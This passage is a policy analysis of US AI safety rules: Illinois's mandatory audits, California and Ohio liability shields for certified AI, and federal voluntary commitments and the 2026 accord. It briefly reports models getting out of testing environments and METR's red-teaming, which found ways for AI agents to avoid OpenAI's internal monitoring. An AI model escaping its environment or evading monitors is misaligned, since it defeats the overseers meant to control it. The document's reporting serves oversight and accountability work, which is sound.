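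In the Tern example, California and New York provide for the fine but leave the chance of detection closer to 10%. An employee might report a broken promise, or an official might notice that a published report doesn't match the framework. New York doesn't require an auditor, but one would find more to check in a New York framework because developers there must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. California and Illinois ask only how developers "approach" it.

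### What compulsion gains

The main gain from a mandate is that developers cannot opt out, even if their customers care little about harm to strangers. Illinois will also make it easy to check which developers are covered. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state. Those that operate without filing will face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The state will publish a list of developers that have filed.

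A legal duty also stops a developer from gaining an advantage over its rivals by skipping the audit. In the race model of Han and colleagues, a rule that made both developers be careful could leave both better off. Illinois's law does not fully require such care, because a developer may loosen its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that is falling behind can therefore lawfully lower its standards, although it has to do so publicly.

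A mandatory audit costs smaller companies a larger share of their revenue. If preparation and audit fees came to $3 million, a company at the threshold would spend 0.6% of its annual revenue on them, while a company earning $17 billion a quarter would spend less than 0.005%.

Outsiders should also get more comparable information, because every report must cover the same subjects and a developer can't publish only in good years. Readers will be able to compare companies' internal controls and see whether a company fixed last year's problems. Comparing compliance is harder because each company writes its own framework. If Tern promises ten safeguards and keeps nine, its report could look worse than the report of a rival that promised three and kept them all.

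### How a mandate could change little

Auditing developers against their own promises rewards them for promising less. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), which supports the Illinois law, criticises several labs' frameworks for statements such as "we may also solicit external expert input". No auditor can establish whether a company has broken a promise like that. An audit duty may encourage vaguer language, because a developer that departs from a precise commitment risks a published deviation and a fine. Developers must address ten required topics, but there is no minimum for what they must promise on each one. The centre wants other states to define what counts as an adequate framework.

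A related risk is that developers will treat the legal minimum as the goal. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, quoted in Schweikert (2026), *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, asked whether such laws would lead to stronger rules or let "relatively modest baseline accountability standards" become the long-term norm. Disclosure theory suggests one way this could happen. If every developer has a clean report, a clean report no longer distinguishes the best developer from the rest, and extra effort brings no reward unless readers look past the headline finding.

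Revenue thresholds leave another gap, because a start-up could train a very dangerous model before it earned $500 million. It would then have to publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents, but not hire an auditor. It is sensible to consider whether a company can pay for an audit, but revenue is a poor guide to how much harm its model could do. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and they required a yearly review of the law's definitions, with the first due by January 2027. In Illinois, the emergency management agency must include any recommended changes to the Act in an annual report that starts by January 2029.

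The Act exempts any company whose group earned $500 million or less, but opponents thought its thresholds would cover too many companies. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers, which is hard to reconcile with the exemption. He made a stronger point when he said that, as the industry grows, $500 million "is actually not that much money", since the Act does not automatically adjust the threshold.

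The developer also chooses its auditor, pays it and can replace it the next year. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the audit's results, but an auditor may still hope for another contract. If that contract were worth $1 million a year and a harsh report raised the chance of losing it from 10% to 60%, the report would cost the auditor $500,000 in expected fees in the following year alone. The pressure could be especially strong in AI because so few developers are large enough to need the audit. Illinois does not license auditors or require developers to change them periodically, whereas California's voluntary framework at least gives auditors official recognition. Experiments in other industries have tested whether auditors become more honest when the companies they inspect no longer choose and pay them.

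Finding a qualified auditor may be difficult too. Latham & Watkins expects the Act's requirements to considerably limit the number of eligible auditors at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, was more optimistic and pointed to small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expects the law itself to attract people to the field before 2028. That fits the earlier finding that certifiers invest when they expect enough demand.

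### How the audit became law

Lawmakers can also weaken a mandate considerably before it passes. California's dropped the audit requirement from SB 53 and, according to a California State Assembly analysis, reduced its maximum fine from $10 million. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed amendments with the legislature, and the final version closely follows California's law. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says New York's audit clause was lost through months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence. Glachant modelled this kind of lobbying.

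The audit requirement stayed in the Illinois bill, but legislators amended it. Senate Republican leader John Curran complained that nothing in an early version would stop "my next-door neighbor" from acting as an auditor. Legislators then specified who could do the work and what the report should contain. They also postponed the duty from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits under the Act. They made these changes in response to requests from Senate Republicans, the emergency management agency, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0 (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*).

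OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it. One of them, TechNet, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Both companies already had to publish and follow a framework in California, so the Illinois law adds less to their costs than it would for a developer starting from nothing. It also binds their rivals, and both effects may help explain why the companies supported a bill that would subject them to audits.

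AI companies may also prefer a modest law that other states copy to a stricter or less predictable one. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's position. Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, includes independent audits among the core elements that states should adopt, hopes that matching state laws will become a national standard, and warns against "policy creep" beyond those elements. In its public statement, Anthropic stressed enforceable accountability. We can't tell from either company's support how it will behave when an auditor finds a problem.

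The federal government could still stop the experiment. In an executive order, President Donald Trump told the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold some federal grants from states with such laws. Illinois acted despite the administration's strong opposition (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In June 2026, shortly before Pritzker signed the bill, AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported no indication that the White House had taken a state to court over an AI law or withheld money.

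Congress could also replace the state laws, and several federal bills now propose national rules. Illinois planned for this by letting developers follow federal rules instead if those rules are at least substantially equivalent and include independent audits. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal rules would also violate the Illinois Act. Only the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, can sue for the Act's main fines. In September 2026 he and a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI immediately without taking away the states' ability to oversee the industry.

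## Can protection in court draw companies into a voluntary scheme?

California does not require AI developers to hire an auditor, as Illinois will from 2028, so it needs another way to get them to join its voluntary scheme. One option is to give companies more legal protection when they are sued if their AI has passed an outside check. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's SB 813, has promoted this idea. By October 2025 it was looking for more state lawmakers to introduce such bills, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). California's legislature removed nearly all of the protection from SB 813 before passing it. Ohio's HB 628 still includes strong protection but has not become law.

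Protection in court is valuable to companies because California generally holds people and companies responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. The prospect of paying compensation gives companies a reason to be careful, and the payments help victims recover their losses. Shielding companies from liability can weaken both effects.

### How California's reward shrank

As introduced in March 2025, California's SB 813 would have given companies with certified AI systems something close to immunity. The Attorney General would have designated private certifiers, and a certificate from one of them would have been an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Such a defence can defeat a claim even if the victim proves that the company was careless. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), notes that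 the defence would have protected deployers and users of a certified system as well as its developer. Only intentional misconduct would have been excluded.

In response to the committee's concerns, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to weaken the protection for developers and remove it for deployers. A court would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, but a victim could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence to the contrary. An internal email about a known fault might have been enough.

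By June 2026 the bill had become a plan for a seven-member state commission to write safety standards, with no special protection for audited companies in injury cases. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records a July amendment that restored a little protection by making an audit under one of the commission's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its standards but kept a version of that clause. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January.

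The final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, offers audited companies very little. The clause covers "the fact that an audit has been performed", whatever the result. A developer could get the same benefit from an auditor that is not a state-designated independent verification organisation (IVO). The audit must follow a standard "identified" under the law, but the law has no clear procedure for identifying standards. The state has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating IVOs.

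The clause may not change how courts treat audits. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued, in opposing the 2025 version, that a company could already cite compliance with meaningful safety standards as evidence of due care. If they were right, the final law mostly confirms what defence lawyers could already do.

AB 1405, the companion measure to SB 813, requires AI auditors to register from 2029. An earlier version of SB 813, from June, would have taken effect only if AB 1405 passed. The registry could make a competent auditor easier to find, but it does not give the developer any further protection in court.

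### Ohio's stronger shield

HB 628 would have Ohio's Attorney General license IVOs to check AI for particular risks. Companies would be free not to use them. As Maisva (2026), in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, explains, a court would presume that a defendant is not liable for a personal injury or property damage if three conditions hold:

1. An IVO's verification of the AI was in force when the injury happened.
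2. The injury arose from a risk that the IVO had a licence to verify and did verify for that AI.
3. If the licence covers only certain markets, the AI falls within one of them.

The second condition keeps a company from using a certificate about one danger to escape responsibility for another. If an IVO had checked only whether an AI system could damage property, the presumption would not apply when the system injured someone. California's original defence did not include this condition.

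To defeat the presumption, a victim would have to prove that the defendant did at least one of six things:

- engaged in intentional, willful or reckless misconduct;
- obtained verification through important false statements or omissions;
- broke a commitment it had made to the IVO;
- failed to meet a condition of the verification;
- failed to tell the IVO about newly identified risks or other required information;
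- failed to make a correction that the IVO had ordered.

The victim would also have to prove that this conduct was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Both points would require "clear and convincing evidence", which means showing that each is highly probable. Courts do not give that an exact number, but 75% is a reasonable illustration. In an ordinary civil case, the victim only has to show that a claim is more likely than not, or just over 50% likely.

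The list does not include ordinary carelessness or a mistake by the IVO. A company that was honest with the IVO and followed every instruction would probably keep its protection even if a more careful company would have prevented the injury.

### One injury under both laws

Suppose Tern, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, sells hospitals a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The tool gives low priority to a woman who is having a heart attack. She waits four hours, suffers permanent heart damage and sues Tern for $2 million. A few months earlier, a licensed IVO had checked the tool for dangerous ranking errors in hospitals. After that check, three hospitals told Tern that the tool underrates chest pain in women, but Tern did not warn the IVO or fix the problem.

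Under California's law, she has to show that Tern probably failed to take ordinary care and that this failure probably caused her injury. Tern can present the audit, which the law makes relevant if it followed an identified standard, and she can present the three complaints. The jury weighs the audit and the complaints together. The audit might help her if the auditor had told Tern to act on complaints like these.

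In Ohio, all three conditions hold, so the court starts by presuming that Tern is not liable. The patient's best argument is that Tern hid a newly identified risk from its IVO. She must also show that the concealment caused her injury, most likely by proving that the IVO would have demanded a fix in time. Evidence that makes this 65% likely would meet the ordinary standard of proof but probably not Ohio's higher one. The hospital might also be able to use the presumption, because HB 628 does not limit it to developers.

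Now suppose nobody had complained, but Tern had tested the tool on too few women and the IVO had missed the problem too. The table compares what would happen to the patient's claim in each situation.

| Text | If Tern hid the complaints | If Tern was honest but careless |
|---|---|---|
| California bill, March 2025 | Fails unless she proves intentional misconduct | Fails |
| California bill with April 2025 amendment | Can succeed if she presents contrary evidence | Can succeed if she presents contrary evidence |
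| California law, September 2026 | Can succeed under ordinary rules | Can succeed under ordinary rules |
| Ohio HB 628 | Can succeed with clear and convincing proof of concealment and cause | Probably fails |

### The price of a strong shield

A shield strong enough to attract companies can also make them less careful. Suppose injury claims would cost Tern $15 million a year, or $10 million if it spent $3 million on an extra safeguard. Without a shield, Tern buys the safeguard because doing so lowers its total cost from $15 million to $13 million.

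In the earlier example, joining the voluntary scheme would cost Tern $2.5 million more than it would gain from extra sales and public contracts. Legal protection therefore has to be worth more than that for Tern to join. The next table uses invented figures for how much each kind of protection would reduce Tern's payments. It assumes that victims would otherwise recover all their losses and that the certifier does not require the safeguard.

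| Protection | Reduction in Tern's payments | Value to Tern | Does Tern join? | Does Tern buy the safeguard? | Harm left uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-immunity | 90% | $11.5 million | Yes | No | $13.5 million |
| Ohio-style presumption | 60% | $7 million | Yes | No | $9 million |
| California's clause | 5% | $0.5 million | No | Yes | None |

Under the Ohio-style presumption, Tern pays only 40% of the cost of injuries. The $3 million safeguard would save it only $2 million, so Tern stops buying it. The cost of injuries rises from $10 million to $15 million, of which victims recover only $6 million.

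The California Senate Judiciary Committee feared something similar, that certified developers would have little economic reason to do more than certification required. In one of its examples, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the March 2025 text, the pedestrian's family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable. The committee also thought deployers would have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them might make later harm look intentional.

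A strict certifier could restore much of the lost care. If Tern's IVO required the safeguard, Tern would buy it and still save $6 million on legal costs and safeguards combined, enough to make joining worthwhile. Injury costs would return to $10 million, but victims would still bear $6 million of that, because the certifier wouldn't compensate people injured despite the safeguard. Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund could cover those losses, but HB 628 includes neither.

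So the case for a strong shield depends heavily on the verifier. HB 628 gives IVOs some reason to be strict. They must monitor the AI they verify and withdraw verification if a company ignores their corrections. One serious accident could also put an IVO out of business, because the Attorney General must revoke its licence if AI it verified causes material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent. However, the Attorney General may give the IVO a chance to fix the problem.

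Other parts of the bill are more permissive. An IVO could change its requirements as soon as it notified the Attorney General, who would then have six months to reject the change. If the change loosened the requirements, a company that met the new ones would apparently have the shield in the meantime. The California committee also expected certifiers to lower their standards as they competed for clients. It noted that Fathom, which sponsored the California bill, considered itself one of the few organisations qualified to become a certifier.

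A strong shield would also change which companies join. In the disclosure models, safer companies have more reason to certify because buyers reward them, but a liability shield is worth most to companies that expect many claims. A 60% reduction saves $6 million for a company that expects $10 million in claims and $600,000 for one that expects $1 million. Attracting riskier companies could be useful if it brings dangerous products in front of strict verifiers, but if the verifiers are lax, the shield would mostly protect the companies most likely to hurt people.

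### Would a weak reward attract anyone?

California's clause avoids most of these problems because it takes very little away from victims, but it also gives developers little reason to join. An audit might increase a developer's legal risk by creating a written record of faults that the developer was slow to fix. Developers that expect a clean audit have less to fear from that record, so the few that join may already be relatively careful.

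Connecticut's pilot offers a similar reward, since a verification may count as evidence in some civil cases. According to *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5*, an article from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a verification creates no presumption of compliance and no defence when the state's attorney general enforces the law. As noted earlier, Holland & Knight described a presumption. It may have been describing an earlier version, since a legislative summary from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) shows that the pilot was once meant to check compliance with state AI and privacy laws.

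Connecticut's main business association, CBIA, doubts that this is enough. In CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026), vice president Chris Davis argues that verification must "offer real value" if the state wants companies to take part. CBIA also worries that the pilot "opens the door" to compulsory verification. In the theory of regulatory threats, companies join a voluntary scheme to make a mandate less likely, but CBIA fears that a working scheme could make a mandate easier to impose. Companies that share that fear would need a larger reward to join.

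Even strong legal protection may be of little use to a developer if it applies in only one state. Ohio has about 3.5% of the US population. If injuries and claims were spread evenly, and each state's law governed the claims that arose there, Ohio's presumption would leave more than 96% of a national developer's exposure unchanged. Other states could add their own protections, but a developer might then need several verifications. TechNet, a technology trade group, told the California Assembly committee that state frameworks could impose technically incompatible requirements.

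Business groups do not consistently support offering legal protection in exchange for certification. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 813 in March 2025, when it offered near-immunity. The Chamber objected that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, and TechNet preferred established standards bodies. In Ohio, however, the state chamber of commerce testified in favour of HB 628. Lobbyists were responding to particular bills, and individual companies might still choose differently once legal protection was available.

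The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that California's clause telling courts to consider audits could push companies to get them defensively and make a voluntary audit "a de facto expectation". Its letter, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), sent to McNerney the day after the August amendments, also asked for the law to state that having no audit could not, on its own, establish negligence or liability.

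The final law only partly addresses this objection. It does not create liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard", and it does not require audits. But a victim's lawyer could still argue that a careful company would have been audited, and this argument would become more persuasive as audits became more common.

Suppose being the only unaudited developer would add $5 million a year to Tern's expected legal losses, and that this effect is proportional to the share of rivals with audits. Tern needs $2.5 million in legal benefits to join, and California's clause directly provides only $0.5 million, so Tern would join once more than 40% of its rivals had audits. If all developers were like Tern, none would join first, but if enough joined for other reasons, such as public contracts, the rest could quickly follow. BSA's prediction would then be plausible, though California would need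 something besides this clause to get those first developers to join.

### Other states, and the problem of counting

The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as introduced in January, would have created a licensing scheme for IVOs without legal protection for the companies they verify. Legislators reduced the bill to a study, which passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026). The General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires the commission to examine AI risks, ways of measuring them, other states' practices and the cost of a scheme, and to report by 1 November 2026. The listed topics do not include protection from lawsuits.

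The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), introduced in March, copies Ohio's three conditions but leaves out the rules for defeating the presumption. This omission could matter more to victims than anything else in the bill. If Minnesota's courts required only enough contrary evidence to put the company's liability in dispute, the protection would be much weaker than Ohio's.

Ohio's bill appears to have stalled. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* lists three committee hearings, all in March 2026. In November, Trau reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) that legislators were unlikely to approve AI rules before their December deadline. Neither Ohio's strong shield nor California's weak clause has therefore been tested, so it is not yet known how many AI companies either would attract.

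Older safe harbours offer similar protection, but participation in them is hard to measure. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if they had a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably followed a recognised framework. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 offers a defence in state enforcement cases to some companies that find their own violations while following the AI risk framework from NIST, a US standards agency. Companies raise these defences when they face a lawsuit or an enforcement action and do not enrol beforehand, so court records would omit every company that followed a framework and never needed the defence.

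A survey of cybersecurity programmes would overstate the effect of Ohio's 2018 law, because it would include companies that adopted them to satisfy insurers or customers. Comparing Ohio companies with similar ones in neighbouring states, before and after 2018, would give a better estimate. The result still might not apply to AI certification, because a company can qualify for Ohio's legal defence without hiring an outside certifier.

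An IVO scheme could produce much better figures. HB 628 would require each IVO to send state officials a yearly report listing the AI models and applications it had verified. A state advisory council would publish redacted versions, and researchers could compare the lists with the number of products on the market. California's IVOs must report each year on their methods and on changes to their funding and governance. They do not have to report how many companies they audit, so the state's legislators might not find out whether any developer had hired an IVO.

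## Who has joined the US government's voluntary arrangements, and what have they delivered?

The state certification schemes are too new to show how many developers will join them. But the federal government has been asking AI companies for voluntary safety promises since 2023, so there is some record of who joined and, for the oldest promises, what they did next. None of these federal arrangements leads to a certificate, and only the most recent calls for an outside auditor.

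### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities;
- share information about risks;
- protect unreleased models from theft;
- reward outsiders who find flaws;
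- make AI-generated images and sound identifiable;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- research harms to society;
- apply AI to problems such as climate change.

The promises were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues. The White House set up no system for checking whether anyone kept them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the companies' compliance themselves in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items based on their wording. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every item. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if the team had found, by the end of 2024, material the company itself had published showing that it had done what the item described.

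The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 items), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to what the companies promised.

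The kind of company may matter more to the score than the date of signing. Inflection, a start-up, signed in the first group but scored 37%, below the second group's average. The other six early signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build advanced models. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the ten companies outside the forum. Some promises also made little sense for companies outside it, since a company that mostly uses other companies' models has few of its own to protect from theft.

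Performance varied even more between promises than between companies:

| Item | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report what the model should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk the commitments list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
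| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described its model's abilities, which it would have wanted to do anyway to attract customers. Far fewer showed that they had spent money on things buyers rarely ask about. Certification theory predicts roughly this pattern when most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer.

Of the eight promises, the companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92%. That figure is inflated, because companies that made no such models got the points automatically, but the eight companies that did make them still averaged 84%. The worst result was for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also prints an average of 22.9% for this promise, but that is arithmetically impossible if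 eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

These scores measure what companies documented in public, which could be more or less than what they did. Only one of the eight promises was to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their defences against theft, so the 17% might partly reflect secrecy. But the scoring was sometimes generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government for signing agreements that allowed it.

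The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether a company tested its models because of the promise or would have tested them anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they changed.

### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, that let its staff test their models directly. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let CAISI review their models before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026), bringing the number of large developers that have accepted some form of government testing to at least five.

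That is high uptake for an arrangement with no legal force, but signing only gives the government permission to examine a company's models. Suppose Tern, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, signs an agreement and then releases four models. CAISI tests three of them before release and finds serious problems in two, and Tern fixes one. Tern counts as a full participant, even though the government tested only 75% of its models and Tern acted on only half of the warnings. To judge what the real agreements have delivered, outsiders would need to know how many models each company released, how many the government tested and how many problems the company fixed.

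### The June 2026 order on early access

On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told several agencies to design a "voluntary framework" within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether an unreleased model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of how good the model is at hacking and other cyber tasks. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get it early.

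The access period is "up to 30 days" before the model goes to those partners, so a developer that handed over its model for a single day would still comply with the text. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm. Trump refused to sign that draft on 21 May. PBS quotes him as saying he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead over China.

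The order states no consequence for a developer that refuses. It also sets no minimum level of safety for models and does not require developers to fix problems the government finds. One clause states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the administration would in any case have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create such a requirement lawfully.

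Lawyers doubted from the start that the text would determine how the system worked. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use its early access to models to "impose soft mandates" or win concessions from developers. The firm also pointed out that a classified threshold lets officials widen the review without telling the public.

OpenAI said within days that it would comply, as *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reported. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, because of security concerns, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI agreed to offer it at first only to a limited group that the government had vetted. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal,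 2026) relays a report that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

This went beyond the order, which describes the developer and the government choosing early partners together and gives officials no veto over anyone else. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", but called it the best way to work with the administration towards wider access.

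Two weeks earlier, in the second week of June, the government had banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic" and suggested that it might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. The ban was not part of the voluntary framework, but OpenAI had just seen a rival lose access to its foreign customers, which could easily have made a government request harder to refuse.

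#### Is this a licence in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Reddy claims more narrowly, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, that within a few weeks of the order the government had used the voluntary system to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models.

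The narrower claim is better supported, because a true licensing system would require approval for every covered model, and the public record from June contains only one request, which a company accepted, and one ban. Two cases in a month are still a lot, given how few companies release such models.

It is hard to say more because the government has kept the rules secret. The administration finalised the framework in August, but it was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared on 10 September. In mid-October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* still listed which models the framework covers among the things the public did not know. Because people outside the government don't know which companies are eligible, they can't calculate uptake. Secrecy also weakens one of the usual rewards for joining, since a developer can't easily show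 customers that it has met a standard they are not allowed to read.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the discussions who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". If that is right, officials decide what happens to a company that refuses, and the company can't look up the penalty beforehand.

### The September accord

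On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. (Trump told federal agencies the same day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.) According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the accord followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had got out of their testing environments, and the companies promised, among other things, to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.

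The idea for the accord came from the industry. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg discussed it with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner and circulated a draft before the companies met Trump for lunch, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support among the guests, and he and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text.

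Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were also at the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments and scored well above average on them. At least eight large companies were represented at the lunch, so at most 75% of them signed. The accord has far fewer signatories than the 2023 commitments, although it includes xAI, which had not signed those.

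The accord sets no penalties, and in September it had no dates either. Trump called it "morally binding". Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei described it as a start. Trump's adviser David Sacks, however, treated it as if its goal had already been met, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

On 3 December the signatories met the administration's AI task force and accepted deadlines. The White House's list of companies includes SpaceX, which Elon Musk also runs, instead of xAI. The table combines the four promises with the new dates, as reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) and *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026).

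| Promise in September | What the companies must do, and by when |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and behaviour | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
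| An independent board committee that oversees the rest | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The first deadline is still a few weeks away, so only joining can be measured so far. The dates do make the promises easier to check, because by New Year a journalist can ask each company which outside auditor it has hired, if any. The later steps are looser. A company only has to aim for a board meeting, and, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December, receive no report for two years and still have met its deadline.

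#### What counts as an auditor?

The reported terms call for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" without defining any of those words. They don't specify who is qualified, whether the auditor may have other business with the company, what evidence it must see or whether anyone else will read its findings. The Illinois law at least has rules on all four points.

The auditor's task has also changed. In September it was to assess whether a company's controls were working, but the December statement refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could be a much bigger job. As in Illinois, an auditor who only assesses controls could give weak ones a clean report, while one who monitors model safety might have to say that the model was dangerous. The companies will probably choose whichever reading suits them, at least until the task force says which it meant.

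No federal agency has a stated duty to check compliance. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission when he listed agencies that could deal with bad actors. The FTC polices deceptive business claims, so it would be an obvious choice to pursue a company that falsely claimed to have had an audit.

### Evaluators already inside the companies

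When the task force set its dates, two of the signatories had partly met the third promise or were about to. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described a similar arrangement with four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Those assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

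This kind of access has already produced more visible results than the accord. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and they found that nobody was monitoring an important stage of training, in which models learn by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such training for its most capable models. It might have made that change without METR, but outsiders can see what was wrong and what has changed.

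In November, METR reported on how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment without being able to check the evidence behind it.

Because the accord accepts an "evaluator", Anthropic and OpenAI could presumably name METR and meet the December deadline with little extra effort. If so, the companies that already do the most would have to change the least, as is usual in voluntary schemes. The accord's effect on safety would then depend mainly on Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and on how thorough an examination each agrees to.

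### Choice, fear or pressure?

Every arrangement with a public list of participants includes most of the leading American developers. There are at least three explanations, and they have different implications for a voluntary certification scheme.

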